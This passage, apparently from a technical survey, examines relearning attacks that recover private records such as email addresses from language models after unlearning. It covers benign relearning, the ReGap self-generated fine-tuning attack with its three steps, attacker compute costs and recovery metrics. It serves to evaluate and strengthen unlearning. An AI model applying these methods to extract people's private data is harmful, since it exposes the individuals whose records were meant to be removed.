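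An address that appeared once beside its owner's name seems much safer than one repeated in an email signature. This may simply be because the model never memorised the rare pair well, since repetition strengthens both the original memory and the link that the attack exploits.

The kind of text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, while a list of women's names restored it in 20% of tests. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, the same as gibberish, although it contained the word that should trigger "Mark".

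### Wording counts for more than topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested the effect of wording directly. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors, then asked it to name them from details such as a place and date of birth, in questions with openings like "What is the full name of the author". The attacker had either a dataset of other questions about the same authors or a dataset of questions with the same wording about different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

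To check that the datasets differed as intended, they measured the similarity of two strings by

$$Sim(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other, and $|s|$ is a string's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-wording data and 0.23 for the same-author data.

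In one comparison at four points during the attack, the same-author data recovered none of the names, while the same-wording data recovered 20% at the first point and 70% to 80% at the later ones. This is surprising because the same-author data contained the names, in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". Neither dataset taught a retrained model to answer any of the test questions, so the recovered names were already in the unlearned model's weights. The test covered only ten authors, so each name changes the result by about ten percentage points, but the same-wording data also worked better after NPO and after SCRUB, another unlearning method.

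The explanation seems to be that gradient ascent suppresses stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names that follow them. Its loss covers every token of an answer, and the stock phrases recur across many answers, so they are pushed down by many examples and each name by only a few. Yoon and colleagues checked this by giving the unlearned model the stock phrase and letting it continue. It gave the correct name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. The model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer, and any data with the same wording would restore that ability.

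This makes it more likely that gradient ascent in *PrivUn* merely trained the model not to answer prompts like "Tell me the email address of". If so, an attacker may need only other questions in the same style, and nothing from the forget set.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar result for Harry Potter, whom the model had learned about in its original training. They made the model unlearn fan discussions and trivia, then tested it on ten questions such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" Fine-tuning on passages about Harry and his friends had little effect, although the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought the answers back, sometimes to their original quality.

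An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded the opposite, that recovery depends on how closely the attacker's text matches the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the attacker trained longer on some than on others. When they trained equally long on each dataset and took the best score at any point, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about him.

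They attribute this to wording too, since the filler's similarity to the forgotten text (0.182) is close to that of the passages about Harry (0.189). This is not very convincing, because any two unrelated passages may get roughly the same score from a character count. The simpler reading is that almost any fine-tuning reversed the unlearning in that test. Taking the best score also makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because a real attacker does not have the answers and so cannot tell when to stop.

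Another of their experiments compared fine-tuning data worded like the unlearned text with data worded like the test questions. They made a model unlearn a passage on enzymes, then replaced the passage's important words with nonsense, as in "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". Fine-tuning on these sentences restored nearly all the answers, while fine-tuning on nonsense questions phrased like the test questions restored far fewer. So an attacker would do better to imitate the unlearned text. But the nonsense sentences kept the name of the main enzyme, ACE, so topic may have helped here after all.

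### Unrelated text

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared equal amounts of data from different sources. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, in 100 successive rounds to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to zero. The table shows what fine-tuning then restored. The first column gives the amount of fine-tuning data as a share of the forget set.

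| Amount of data | Forget-set data | Retain-set data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set restored slightly more of the forgotten information than fine-tuning on ten times as much unrelated text. This is the clearest comparison of data sources so far, but it needs two corrections before it can be applied to private records.

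The forget-set column partly measures what the model learns from the attacker's data. At 100% of the forget set, the attacker trains on everything in the test, so the model could relearn it all from scratch.

The results in the unrelated column probably reflect repair of the model more than memory of the unlearned data. Gradient ascent had broken the whole model. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model did no better than chance on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Training on any ordinary text would help such a model produce language again, and this would restore some accuracy on abstracts and code.

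Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this reading. They used a more selective method, WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights, and the model still scored 51.4% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on unrelated text then raised accuracy on the forget set only from 27.8% to 31.5%, far below the original 78.9%. Versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 gained about five and seven points under similar conditions. So unrelated text may help an attacker little unless unlearning seriously damaged the model.

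### The model's own output

Li and colleagues designed an attack, ReGap, for someone who has no private records at all. The attacker needs a list of names, which can include the targets' names, and a model that reveals its token probabilities. The attack has three steps:

1. Ask the model for each person's address. Keep the most likely answer and five random samples, and discard anything that does not look like an address.
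2. Compute the model's average loss per token on each answer, and keep the 50 answers with the lowest loss.
3. Fine-tune the model on those 50 answers with LoRA.

It is not obvious that this should do anything. If a model trains on plain random samples of its own output, the average push on its weights is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

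The first equality holds because $\nabla\log\pi$ equals $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so the probability cancels. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. ReGap avoids this balance because it favours likely answers in both sampling and selection. Most of these answers are wrong but have the right form.

The models had learned Enron addresses and then trained on Wikipedia articles, as in *Janus*. The next table gives the recovery rate on 100 target records. Results that involved training are averaged over three runs. "Random choice" means 50 of the model's own answers picked at random.

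| Model | Before the attack | Random choice | ReGap | 50 genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23.0% | 39.0% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42.0% | 53.0% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.0% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% | – |

ReGap added between 6 and 21 percentage points. The selection step matters a lot for the two larger GPT-2 models and hardly at all for GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-1.7B. All six models produced at least a fifth of the addresses before the attack, so the test measures how much the attack improves partial recall. An unlearned model that produces no addresses would be harder to attack.

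The addresses were also easy to guess, because Li and colleagues made up each person's name from the address itself. For example, alice.smith@domain.com became the address of "Alice Smith". They therefore needed to compare against a model that had never seen the targets. They took the adapters (the small matrices that LoRA trains) from the attack on GPT-2 Medium and added them, unchanged, to another GPT-2 Medium trained the same way but without the 100 target records. The adapters raised recovery from 42% to 63% on the model that had seen the targets, while recovery on the other stayed at 13%.

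So about 13 of the 100 addresses were guessable, and the 21 extra ones depended on what the model had seen before. The control is imperfect because the adapters were fitted to the exposed model and may have less effect on the unexposed one. Running the whole attack on the unexposed model, including the generation of new examples, would have been a stricter test. Still, the two models had nearly the same training, so a poor fit is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

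Another worry is that some of the generated answers were correct, which would mean the attacker was training on the targets' real addresses. This happened in a variant that used names taken from email headers. Recovery from GPT-2 Large rose from 29% to 84%, but about half of the 50 selected examples contained a target's true address. To avoid this, Li and colleagues repeated the main attack with invented names that appeared in none of the data. None of the 1,500 generated answers for either model contained a target's address, and recovery still rose by 15.3 points on GPT-2 Medium and 14.0 on GPT-2 Large.

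ReGap fails on records like Corvane's. When Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character addresses, GPT-2 Medium learned 95% of the pairs, recalled 1% after the Wikipedia training, and still recalled 1% after ReGap. They did not test whether genuine records would recover these pairs, so the addresses may have been gone from the weights, or they may have still been there but ReGap could not recover them.

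ReGap also did almost nothing after explicit unlearning with NPO. Recovery rose from 71.0% to 71.3% on a mildly unlearned GPT-2 Medium and stayed at 32.0% on a more strongly unlearned one. The mild version had hardly unlearned anything, since it still gave 71 of the 100 addresses. The experiment again included no attack with genuine records for comparison. In *PrivUn*, 50 examples recovered 56.83% of the known addresses from a Llama model after NPO. The models differ, but the contrast suggests a weakness in ReGap more than a strength in NPO.

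### Why training on one record can restore another

A fine-tuning step on one record helps recover another whenever their gradients point in broadly the same direction. Gradient alignment also explains how forgetting spreads between records in *PrivUn*.

It is easy to see why they would. Suppose that each record's gradient is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a specific part $u_i$. The shared part covers everything that the records have in common, such as answering the question and producing something that looks like an address. The specific part covers the address itself. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to $s$, then for any two records $i$ and $j$

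$$\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j = (s+u_i)\cdot(s+u_j) \approx \lVert s\rVert^2$$

Training on anyone's record therefore helps with everyone else's, through the shared part alone.

This simple model also suggests why ten records do almost as well as 30. The specific parts cancel out as the attacker averages over more records. With $n$ records, the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and a target's gradient is about

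$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2/n}}$$

where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the typical size of a specific part. If the two parts are equally large, this gives 0.50 for one record, 0.67 for ten and 0.70 for 30, and it can never exceed 0.71. Recovery rates need not follow the cosine, but the *Janus* results level off in much the same way.

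The shared part contains nobody's address, so it can only make the model answer again. The content of those answers depends on what is still in the model's weights. This fits the exposure control, where the same adapters helped only the model that had trained on the targets.

Li and colleagues give an exact condition for the attack to reduce the targets' loss. Let $g_T$ be the average gradient over the target records and $g_S$ the average over the attacker's examples. After a step of size $\eta$, the targets' loss is at most

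$$L_T - \eta\, g_T\cdot g_S + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the way. The loss is certain to fall if $g_T\cdot g_S$ is greater than $\beta\eta\lVert g_S\rVert^2/2$, so weakly aligned data may still work if the steps are small enough. A lower loss is not yet a recovered record, however. If the probability of Corvane's address rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still give a different answer.

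The measurements mostly agree with this account. Yoon and colleagues found that, under all three unlearning methods, same-wording questions had gradients much closer to those of the test questions than same-author questions did. On GPT-2 Medium, Li and colleagues measured a cosine similarity with the targets of 0.805 for genuine records, 0.633 for the model's own answers when an earlier version of ReGap chose them, and 0.029 when they were chosen at random.

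Randomly chosen answers were almost unaligned with the targets, but in the main experiment they still raised recovery on the same model from 42% to 53%. The two results come from different versions of the attack, and the alignment may grow during training. Either way, initial alignment alone does not predict how much an attacker will recover.

### What the number of examples leaves out

The authenticity of the examples matters as well as their number. On OPT-1.3B, training on 50 genuine records raised recovery from 21% to 69.7%, while training on 50 of the model's own answers raised it only to 30%. The difference was similarly large for addresses outside enron.com in an earlier version of the experiment, where GPT-2 gave 46.0% of them before the attack, 46.7% after training on its own answers and 80.7% after training on genuine records.

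The examples' similarity to the target also matters. Chen and colleagues used 50 examples each time and varied how many were yahoo.com addresses. When all 50 were, nearly 90% of the addresses the model produced ended in yahoo.com. This would help an attacker who wants a Yahoo user's address and hurt one who wants Corvane's, which is at postbox.example. The result also shows that a model readily copies surface features of the attacker's examples, whether or not it retains any private information.

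The format of the attacker's examples also affects recovery. Using 50 examples in each test, ReGap raised recovery on GPT-2 Medium from 42.0% to 63.0% with its standard questions. Recovery was also 63.0% when Li and colleagues shuffled the questions so that they no longer matched the answers. It was only 41.0% with a generic question that named nobody, and 41.7% with the questions in Chinese.

The same number of examples can therefore take very different amounts of work to obtain. An attacker can write 50 questions in the right style in an afternoon, but has to find a leak before getting 50 genuine records from the Enron emails.

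## The attacker's computation: steps, tokens, operations and money

Once the attacker has examples, they need only the computation for training. Papers usually report training in steps or epochs, which don't measure computation. Converting these figures to computation shows that attacks like those in *PrivUn* need very little, and that step counts are often not comparable.

### Relearning time

The practice of timing an attack comes from image classifiers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained small networks to recognise the faces of ten celebrities, then tried to make them forget one person. They trained each network again on the forgotten pictures and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed threshold $\ell$:

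$$T(\theta) = \min\{t : L_F(\theta_t) \le \ell\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ epochs and $L_F$ for the loss on the forgotten pictures.

This count revealed a failure that was not visible in the error rates. After a form of gradient ascent, one network got every picture of the forgotten person wrong, every retained training picture right and 18.4% of the test pictures wrong. A retrained network had the same three error rates. But the unlearned network relearned the person very quickly, much faster than the retrained one did.

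A relearning time means little without that comparison, because a network that already recognises nine faces may learn a tenth quickly anyway. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a few updates can change a network. Its method takes very few steps to damage an image classifier with a very high learning rate and then repair its general performance.

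The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a ratio, the Anamnesis Index, that builds the comparison in:

$$AIN = \frac{T(\text{unlearned model})}{T(\text{retrained model})}$$

The measurement ends when the model's accuracy comes within a set margin of the original model's, because a model may regain most of its accuracy quickly and the last few points slowly. A value near 1 suggests that the unlearning worked, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains. A value far above 1 would mean that the model has become harder to train than one that never saw the data, which seems more like damage than forgetting.

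In these tests, the attacker trains on the same pictures that the network should have forgotten. Doing this with private records would not count as recovery, so a test for private records has to measure how much computation the attacker needs to recover held-out records while training on other data.

### From steps to operations

A step processes one batch, so the number of tokens in a training run is

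$$D = \text{steps} \times \text{records per batch} \times \text{tokens per record}$$

or, equivalently, records × tokens per record × epochs. To turn tokens into arithmetic, take a model with $N$ parameters. Computing its prediction for one token uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many, $2N$ to pass the error back through the layers and $2N$ to find how each weight should change. Full fine-tuning therefore takes about

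$$C_{full} \approx 6ND$$

operations. LoRA still has to pass the error back through the frozen weights but does not compute their gradients, so it takes about

$$C_{LoRA} \approx 4ND$$

plus a little for the added matrices. Both formulas leave out part of the cost of attention, which is small for short texts.

Consider an attack the size of the larger ones in *PrivUn*, with 50 records and ten epochs on a model with 3.2 billion parameters. If a record, meaning the question and its answer together, takes 30 tokens, the attacker trains on 50 × 30 × 10 = 15,000 tokens. Full fine-tuning then takes

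$$6 \times 3.2\times10^{9} \times 15{,}000 \approx 2.9\times10^{14}$$

operations, and LoRA about $1.9\times10^{14}$. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do up to 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 30% of that speed, full fine-tuning takes about three seconds.

Asking the fine-tuned model all of the roughly 4,100 Enron questions takes about $7.9\times10^{14}$ operations, at $2N$ operations per token and 30 tokens per question. That is nearly three times as many operations as the fine-tuning takes.

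LoRA reduces the arithmetic by only a third, so its main advantage is that it needs less memory. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages. That comes to 51 gigabytes here, which fits on a large data-centre chip but not on a typical gaming card. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 6.4 gigabytes and the rest needs little memory.

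Real runs are slower than the arithmetic suggests. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a typical unlearning run has 500 batches of four texts and takes 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100s. For an eight-billion-parameter model and texts of 512 tokens, the LoRA formula gives about two minutes on three chips at 30% of peak speed. Part of the difference is that unlearning also processes retain-set text, and part is overhead such as loading the model. Even if overhead made the three-second attack ten times slower, it would take half a minute. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is less than two cents. (Fine-tuning services charge in other ways.)

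### Searching for settings that work

The attacker may not know which learning rate to use, and some runs will fail. The full compute cost is the sum over every run:

$$C_{total} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i$$

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average. Trying every combination of five learning rates, three batch sizes and three random seeds takes 45 runs, or $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations for the attack above. This takes a little over two minutes on the same chip and costs about eight cents, so the added cost hardly matters for a small model. For a model a hundred times larger, a search on this scale would cost several dollars by the same arithmetic, and the attacker would need many chips to hold the weights.

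The attacker also has to recognise which run worked. Someone with 50 genuine records can train on 40 and see which run best recovers the other 10. This leaves fewer records for training, so the search for good settings uses data as well as compute. An attacker who has only the model's own answers has nothing to check them against and must guess the settings or copy them from a published attack.

### Fixed budgets, thresholds and areas

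Let $R(c)$ be the recovery rate on held-out records after the attacker has spent an amount of computation $c$, with the data held fixed. Researchers condense this curve into a single number in one of three ways:

| Form | Definition | Better resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery at a fixed budget | $R(c_0)$ | Lower |
| Cost to reach a threshold | $\min\{c : R(c) \ge r\}$ | Higher |
| Area under the recovery curve | $\frac{1}{c_{max}}\int_0^{c_{max}} R(c)\,dc$ | Lower |

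*PrivUn* uses fixed budgets, though not the same one for every method. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) also uses a fixed budget, training a copy of each unlearned classifier on the forget set for five epochs. *TRIAGE* applies one budget to every model. Its forget set concerns hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The attacker fine-tunes with LoRA on 50 documents from that set for five epochs in batches of four, which takes about 65 steps. If the documents are 512 tokens long, the attack takes about $4\times10^{15}$ operations on Llama-3.1-8B, or one to two minutes at the pace of the unlearning runs.

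The score is the accuracy each model regains. Models that had forgotten something and still worked in general regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points. Models that had collapsed regained almost nothing. Models that the unlearning had barely changed also regained almost nothing, because they had little accuracy to regain, so a gain near zero can mean that the unlearning failed completely.

Even among the working models, the gains may be a poor measure of resistance. Unlearning cut RMU's accuracy by 48.4% of its original value. *TRIAGE* reports that the collapsed models fell to chance, which is 25% on this test, and their relative losses imply that the original model scored roughly 56% to 61%. RMU therefore lost about 27 to 29 points, and the attack restored 27. A variant called Adaptive-RMU lost 30 to 33 points and regained 30. The attack thus seems to have undone nearly all the unlearning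 in both models, and the model that had lost more accuracy regained more.

*TRIAGE* acknowledges that it tests a single attack strength and claims only that the ordering of the models is meaningful. But recovery curves can cross, so the ordering may also depend on the attack budget. A weaker attack, stopped after five or ten steps, might have separated methods that look equally fragile after 65 steps.

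Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, report both a threshold and an area. Their method looks for unsupported statements by the model, traces them to about 1% of the internal channels in each layer, and trains small gates that turn those channels down. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on up to 50 examples for at most 1,000 steps. The model regained 90% of the original model's performance after 820 steps, compared with 290 for a model unlearned with NPO and a KL penalty. The area was 31.5 for their model and 42.0 for the NPO model.

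The new method is 2.8 times as resistant as NPO by the threshold, but only a quarter better by the area. Both numbers are correct, though the ratio of 2.8 applies only at 90% of the original performance, and someone who wants one person's address may be satisfied with much less. The area also needs a stated scale. If the NPO model had stayed at 90% from step 290 to step 1,000, those steps alone would have added 64 points to an average over the whole attack. So either recovery fell later on, or the area of 42.0 was calculated on another scale or over fewer steps.

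At the pace of the *TRIAGE* runs, the difference of 530 steps would delay an attacker by only 11 to 16 minutes. The method also leaves every original weight unchanged, so if a developer released the gates as a separate component, an attacker could delete them and need no fine-tuning steps.

Thresholds are least informative when recovery is almost immediate. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) taught a toy model of about 800,000 parameters a secret, edited different parts of the model to suppress it, and then trained directly on the secret. They counted the secret as recovered once the model gave it a probability above 0.90. The unedited model took two steps to reach this threshold. Recovery took one step after an edit to the model's value matrices (part of its attention mechanism), two after an edit to its embeddings, and three after either of the other two edits.

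That last figure is odd, since an unedited model that still knows the secret should pass the threshold before any training. Perhaps the first updates disturbed the model, or the count has a fixed offset. Either way, a difference of one or two steps is not evidence that one edit resists better than another. Quick recovery also doesn't prove that the secret was still in the weights, because the attacker was training the model on it, and Rupa and Andy give no comparable step count for a model that never knew it.

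The area measure has a formal version for classifiers and image generators. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up how far the model still is from full recovery after each step:

$$RCD_K = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[E(\theta_t) - E(\theta^{*})\right]$$

$E$ is the error on the forgotten data, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\theta^{*}$ the weights of a model fully trained on that data. A larger sum means slower relearning. They prefer this sum to earlier measurements in seconds, which show little about how the learning proceeds and also depend on the hardware.

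If $E$ is the loss, a model can score well just by starting with a very high loss. Suppose gradient ascent has reduced the probability of Corvane's address to $10^{-30}$. The loss on that address starts at 69, so even if the model recovers the address within three steps, those steps may add more to the sum than hundreds of steps at a loss of 0.1. Measuring error as the share of records not recovered avoids this problem, because that share cannot exceed 1.

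The area under a recovery curve also depends on how the measurements are spaced along the horizontal axis. *Contrastive Representation Shaping* measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 64 steps. If the axis counts steps evenly, the interval from 32 to 64 steps gets half the weight. If it counts doublings, the early intervals count as much as the late ones, which seems better for measuring attacks that succeed within a few steps.

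### What a step count depends on

Batch size alone can change the number of steps by a factor of 25. Ten passes over 50 records take 500 steps in batches of one, 130 in batches of four, and 20 in batches of 32. All three runs process the same 15,000 tokens and take about the same number of operations. The number of operations per token depends on model size, and a model with 3.2 billion parameters takes about 4,000 times as many as Rupa and Andy's toy model.

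The learning rate changes how much each step accomplishes. Suppose that the error in one direction of the weights shrinks by a constant fraction, so that after $t$ steps it is

$$e_t = (1-\eta h)^t\, e_0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends in that direction. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about $2.3/(\eta h)$ steps when $\eta h$ is small. With $\eta h = 0.01$, this is 230 steps. If unlearning makes the curvature five times smaller, the same attack takes 1,150 steps and the method looks five times as resistant. But an attacker who raises the learning rate fivefold is back to 230.

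An attack may therefore be slow only because it is badly tuned. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues give every unlearned model the same learning rate, which may suit one model better than another. Published settings also vary widely. *Learning with Unlearning* and *TRIAGE* both train for five epochs, but *Learning with Unlearning* uses a learning rate of 0.0001, while *TRIAGE* starts from a peak of 0.00001, which it describes as the conservative end of the usual range. A fairer test would tune the attack separately for each unlearned model and report the best result, along with the compute used in the search.

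There are limits to what tuning can do. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and too high a learning rate makes training unstable in the steepest one. Tran and Woo turn this into a bound on their measure. For gradient descent on a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl),

$$0 \le RCD \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left[L(\theta_0)-L(\theta^{*})\right]$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures at the start of relearning. Roughly, each step removes at least a fraction $\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the remaining error, and adding up the errors that are left gives the bound. So if the direction that restores an address is very flat and some other direction is very steep, recovery can be slow even at the best stable learning rate.

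But the bound gives only a maximum for how long relearning could take, while developers need a minimum, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. A language model's loss is also not convex, and attackers usually use Adam, which partly compensates for flat directions by adjusting the step size for each weight.

Running 65 steps of LoRA is a different attack from running 65 steps of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. LoRA usually starts with one of its two thin matrices at zero, so the other receives no gradient on the first step. The adapter's width and a scaling factor also affect how far a given step moves the model. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

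More steps can also reduce recovery. At first, fine-tuning mostly restores the model's tendency to answer. Once the model has learned the attacker's examples well, further training makes it repeat the names and domains from those examples for everyone, and may overwrite the addresses the attacker wants. In *PrivUn*, for example, the random-mapping model gave fewer of the known addresses after fine-tuning than when prompted directly before it.

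A curve may rise and then fall, which makes it harder to measure a threshold or an area. Reporting the highest point is reasonable only if the attacker could have found it, for instance by testing on a few genuine records kept back from training. Each point on the curve also needs its own run if the learning-rate schedule depends on the run's planned length. *TRIAGE*, for example, lowers the rate steadily to zero over the run, so its model after 30 of 65 steps is not the one a planned 30-step attack would produce.

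### Trading records for computation

A single number hides the choice that an attacker actually has, which is how much to spend on data and how much on training. Let $A(n,c)$ be the set of all attacks that use at most $n$ records and $c$ operations, including failed runs, and let $R(a)$ be the recovery rate of attack $a$. The least computation that recovers a share $r$ of the held-out records is

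$$c_r^{*}(n) = \min\left\{c : \max_{a\in A(n,c)} R(a) \ge r\right\}$$

The least-compute frontier plots $c_r^{*}(n)$, the fewest operations needed for recovery with $n$ records, against $n$. It never rises as $n$ grows, because an attacker can ignore extra records. If a record costs $p_n$ to obtain and an operation costs $p_c$, the cheapest attack uses the $n$ that minimises $p_n n + p_c c_r^{*}(n)$.

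A successful experiment sets an upper limit on the frontier. When 50 records and about $2.9\times10^{14}$ operations recover 54% of the known addresses from the GA model in *PrivUn*, the frontier for 54% passes through or below that point. An unsuccessful experiment shows only that one attack failed. Comparing two unlearning methods by the data and compute that one attack on each needs therefore compares only upper limits, and the method with the higher limit may just have been tested with a weaker attack.

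An attacker with few records can partly make up for it by training for more steps, because the gradient from even a few records points roughly in the right direction. In the simple gradient model of the last section, the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and a target's was 0.50 with one record and 0.67 with ten. For short steps of equal length, progress on the target is proportional to the cosine, so an attacker with one record would need about a third more steps than an attacker with ten. This holds only early in training, because repeating one record keeps pushing the model towards that record's own address. With ten records, those pushes partly cancel out.

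Most existing experiments fix the number of epochs, so they cannot show how well extra training makes up for having fewer records. In *Janus*, an attacker with ten records recovered about twice as many addresses as an attacker with one, but also trained on about ten times as many tokens. Comparing ten records for three epochs with one record for 30 would keep the number of tokens equal and show what the other nine records contribute.

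Computation is much cheaper for an attacker than genuine records. Suppose obtaining each record takes $1 worth of money or effort. Going from 50 records to 100 then costs $50, while doubling the number of epochs in the worked example costs a fraction of a cent. An attacker would therefore try more epochs, learning rates and seeds long before looking for more records.

However, extra computation may not help if the attacker has the wrong data. Rupa and Andy also trained an edited model on background text that never mentioned the secret. After 50 steps, the secret's probability was still below 0.0026, although training directly on the secret had restored it within three steps.

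An attacker can also use computation to generate training data, as in the ReGap attack by Li and colleagues, which trains the model on its own answers. Generating 1,500 answers, at 30 tokens each including the question, takes about $2.9\times10^{14}$ operations on a model with 3.2 billion parameters, the same as the fine-tuning in the worked example. This doubles the cost, which was a fraction of a cent, and removes the need for genuine records. However, the generated answers are often much less effective than genuine records, as they were on OPT-1.3B.

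## Telling recovery apart from guessing and from teaching the data again

When a fine-tuned model outputs Ines Corvane's email address, the address may have still been in its weights after unlearning. But the attacker's records may have contained or implied it, or the model may have guessed it from her name. If Corvane had worked at Enron and the attacker's examples all joined a first initial to a surname, even a model that had never seen her address could produce icorvane@enron.com. The data and compute needed for an attack measure unlearning only if the experiment rules out these other explanations.

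### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger put their definition of removal, that the weights would be the same had the fact been different, in formal terms. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Treat $Y$ as random, as if a coin toss had settled the fact before training began. Unlearning fully removes the fact if and only if

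$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because it would take many training runs with different answers. But a successful attack puts a floor under it. Suppose each fact has $k$ equally likely answers and an attacker, whose own data has no bearing on them, picks the right one with accuracy $a$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

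$$I \;\ge\; \log_2 k - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(k-1)$$

where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. With four possible answers, an accuracy of 83% means that the weights hold at least 1.07 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer. At 25%, which is pure chance, the floor is zero. That result fits complete removal, but it also fits an attack that didn't work. At 0% the floor rises again, to 0.42 bits, because a model that avoids the right answer every time must have some information about it.

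### Training on some facts and scoring others

Deeb and Roger's test gives the attacker some of the forgotten facts and scores the attack on the rest. It needs facts that are independent of one another, so that someone who knew all but one of them still could not guess the last. The developer unlearns the whole set. The experimenter splits it at random into $T$, which the attacker may train on, and $V$, which the attacker never sees. The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on $V$ against the strongest attack:

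$$U^{*} = \arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{T,V}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

In practice, evaluators can't try every attack, so they use one, ordinary fine-tuning on $T$. If the facts are independent, this cannot teach the model anything about $V$, so it can only improve the model's answers on $V$ by undoing whatever stops the model from giving them. Since the developer unlearned $T$ and $V$ together, undoing this should improve answers on both.

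Yoon and colleagues require only that their two datasets have no examples in common, which is a weaker condition than independence. Their same-author questions met this requirement but still contained the names that answered the test questions.

The score in Deeb and Roger's test is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

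They call this the recovery rate, but it compares two recovery rates as we have used the term so far, so "recovery ratio" is a clearer name. It is important to fine-tune the original model too, because practice with the question format can raise the accuracy of a model that has forgotten nothing.

The test used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, and random birthdays. For each set, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts for up to six epochs at six learning rates, then tested it on 157 others. The developer unlearned the facts as plain sentences, while the attack and the scoring used multiple-choice questions with four options, so a method could not pass just by suppressing one format. The unlearning methods were gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training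 on the retain set), RMU, and training on incorrect answers, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

For the three sets of facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, the recovery ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method. Even when RMU damaged the model enough to lower its retain-set accuracy to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the event dates.

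Llama had never seen the invented people in the birthdays dataset, so Deeb and Roger first taught it their birth years by fine-tuning. After unlearning, the ratio was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A Llama that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same kind of attack, which appears to be 49 right answers out of 157. Random guessing would give about 39 on average, and picking the best of several settings could easily account for the other ten. So if the original model scored close to 100%, gradient difference left almost nothing that this attack could recover.

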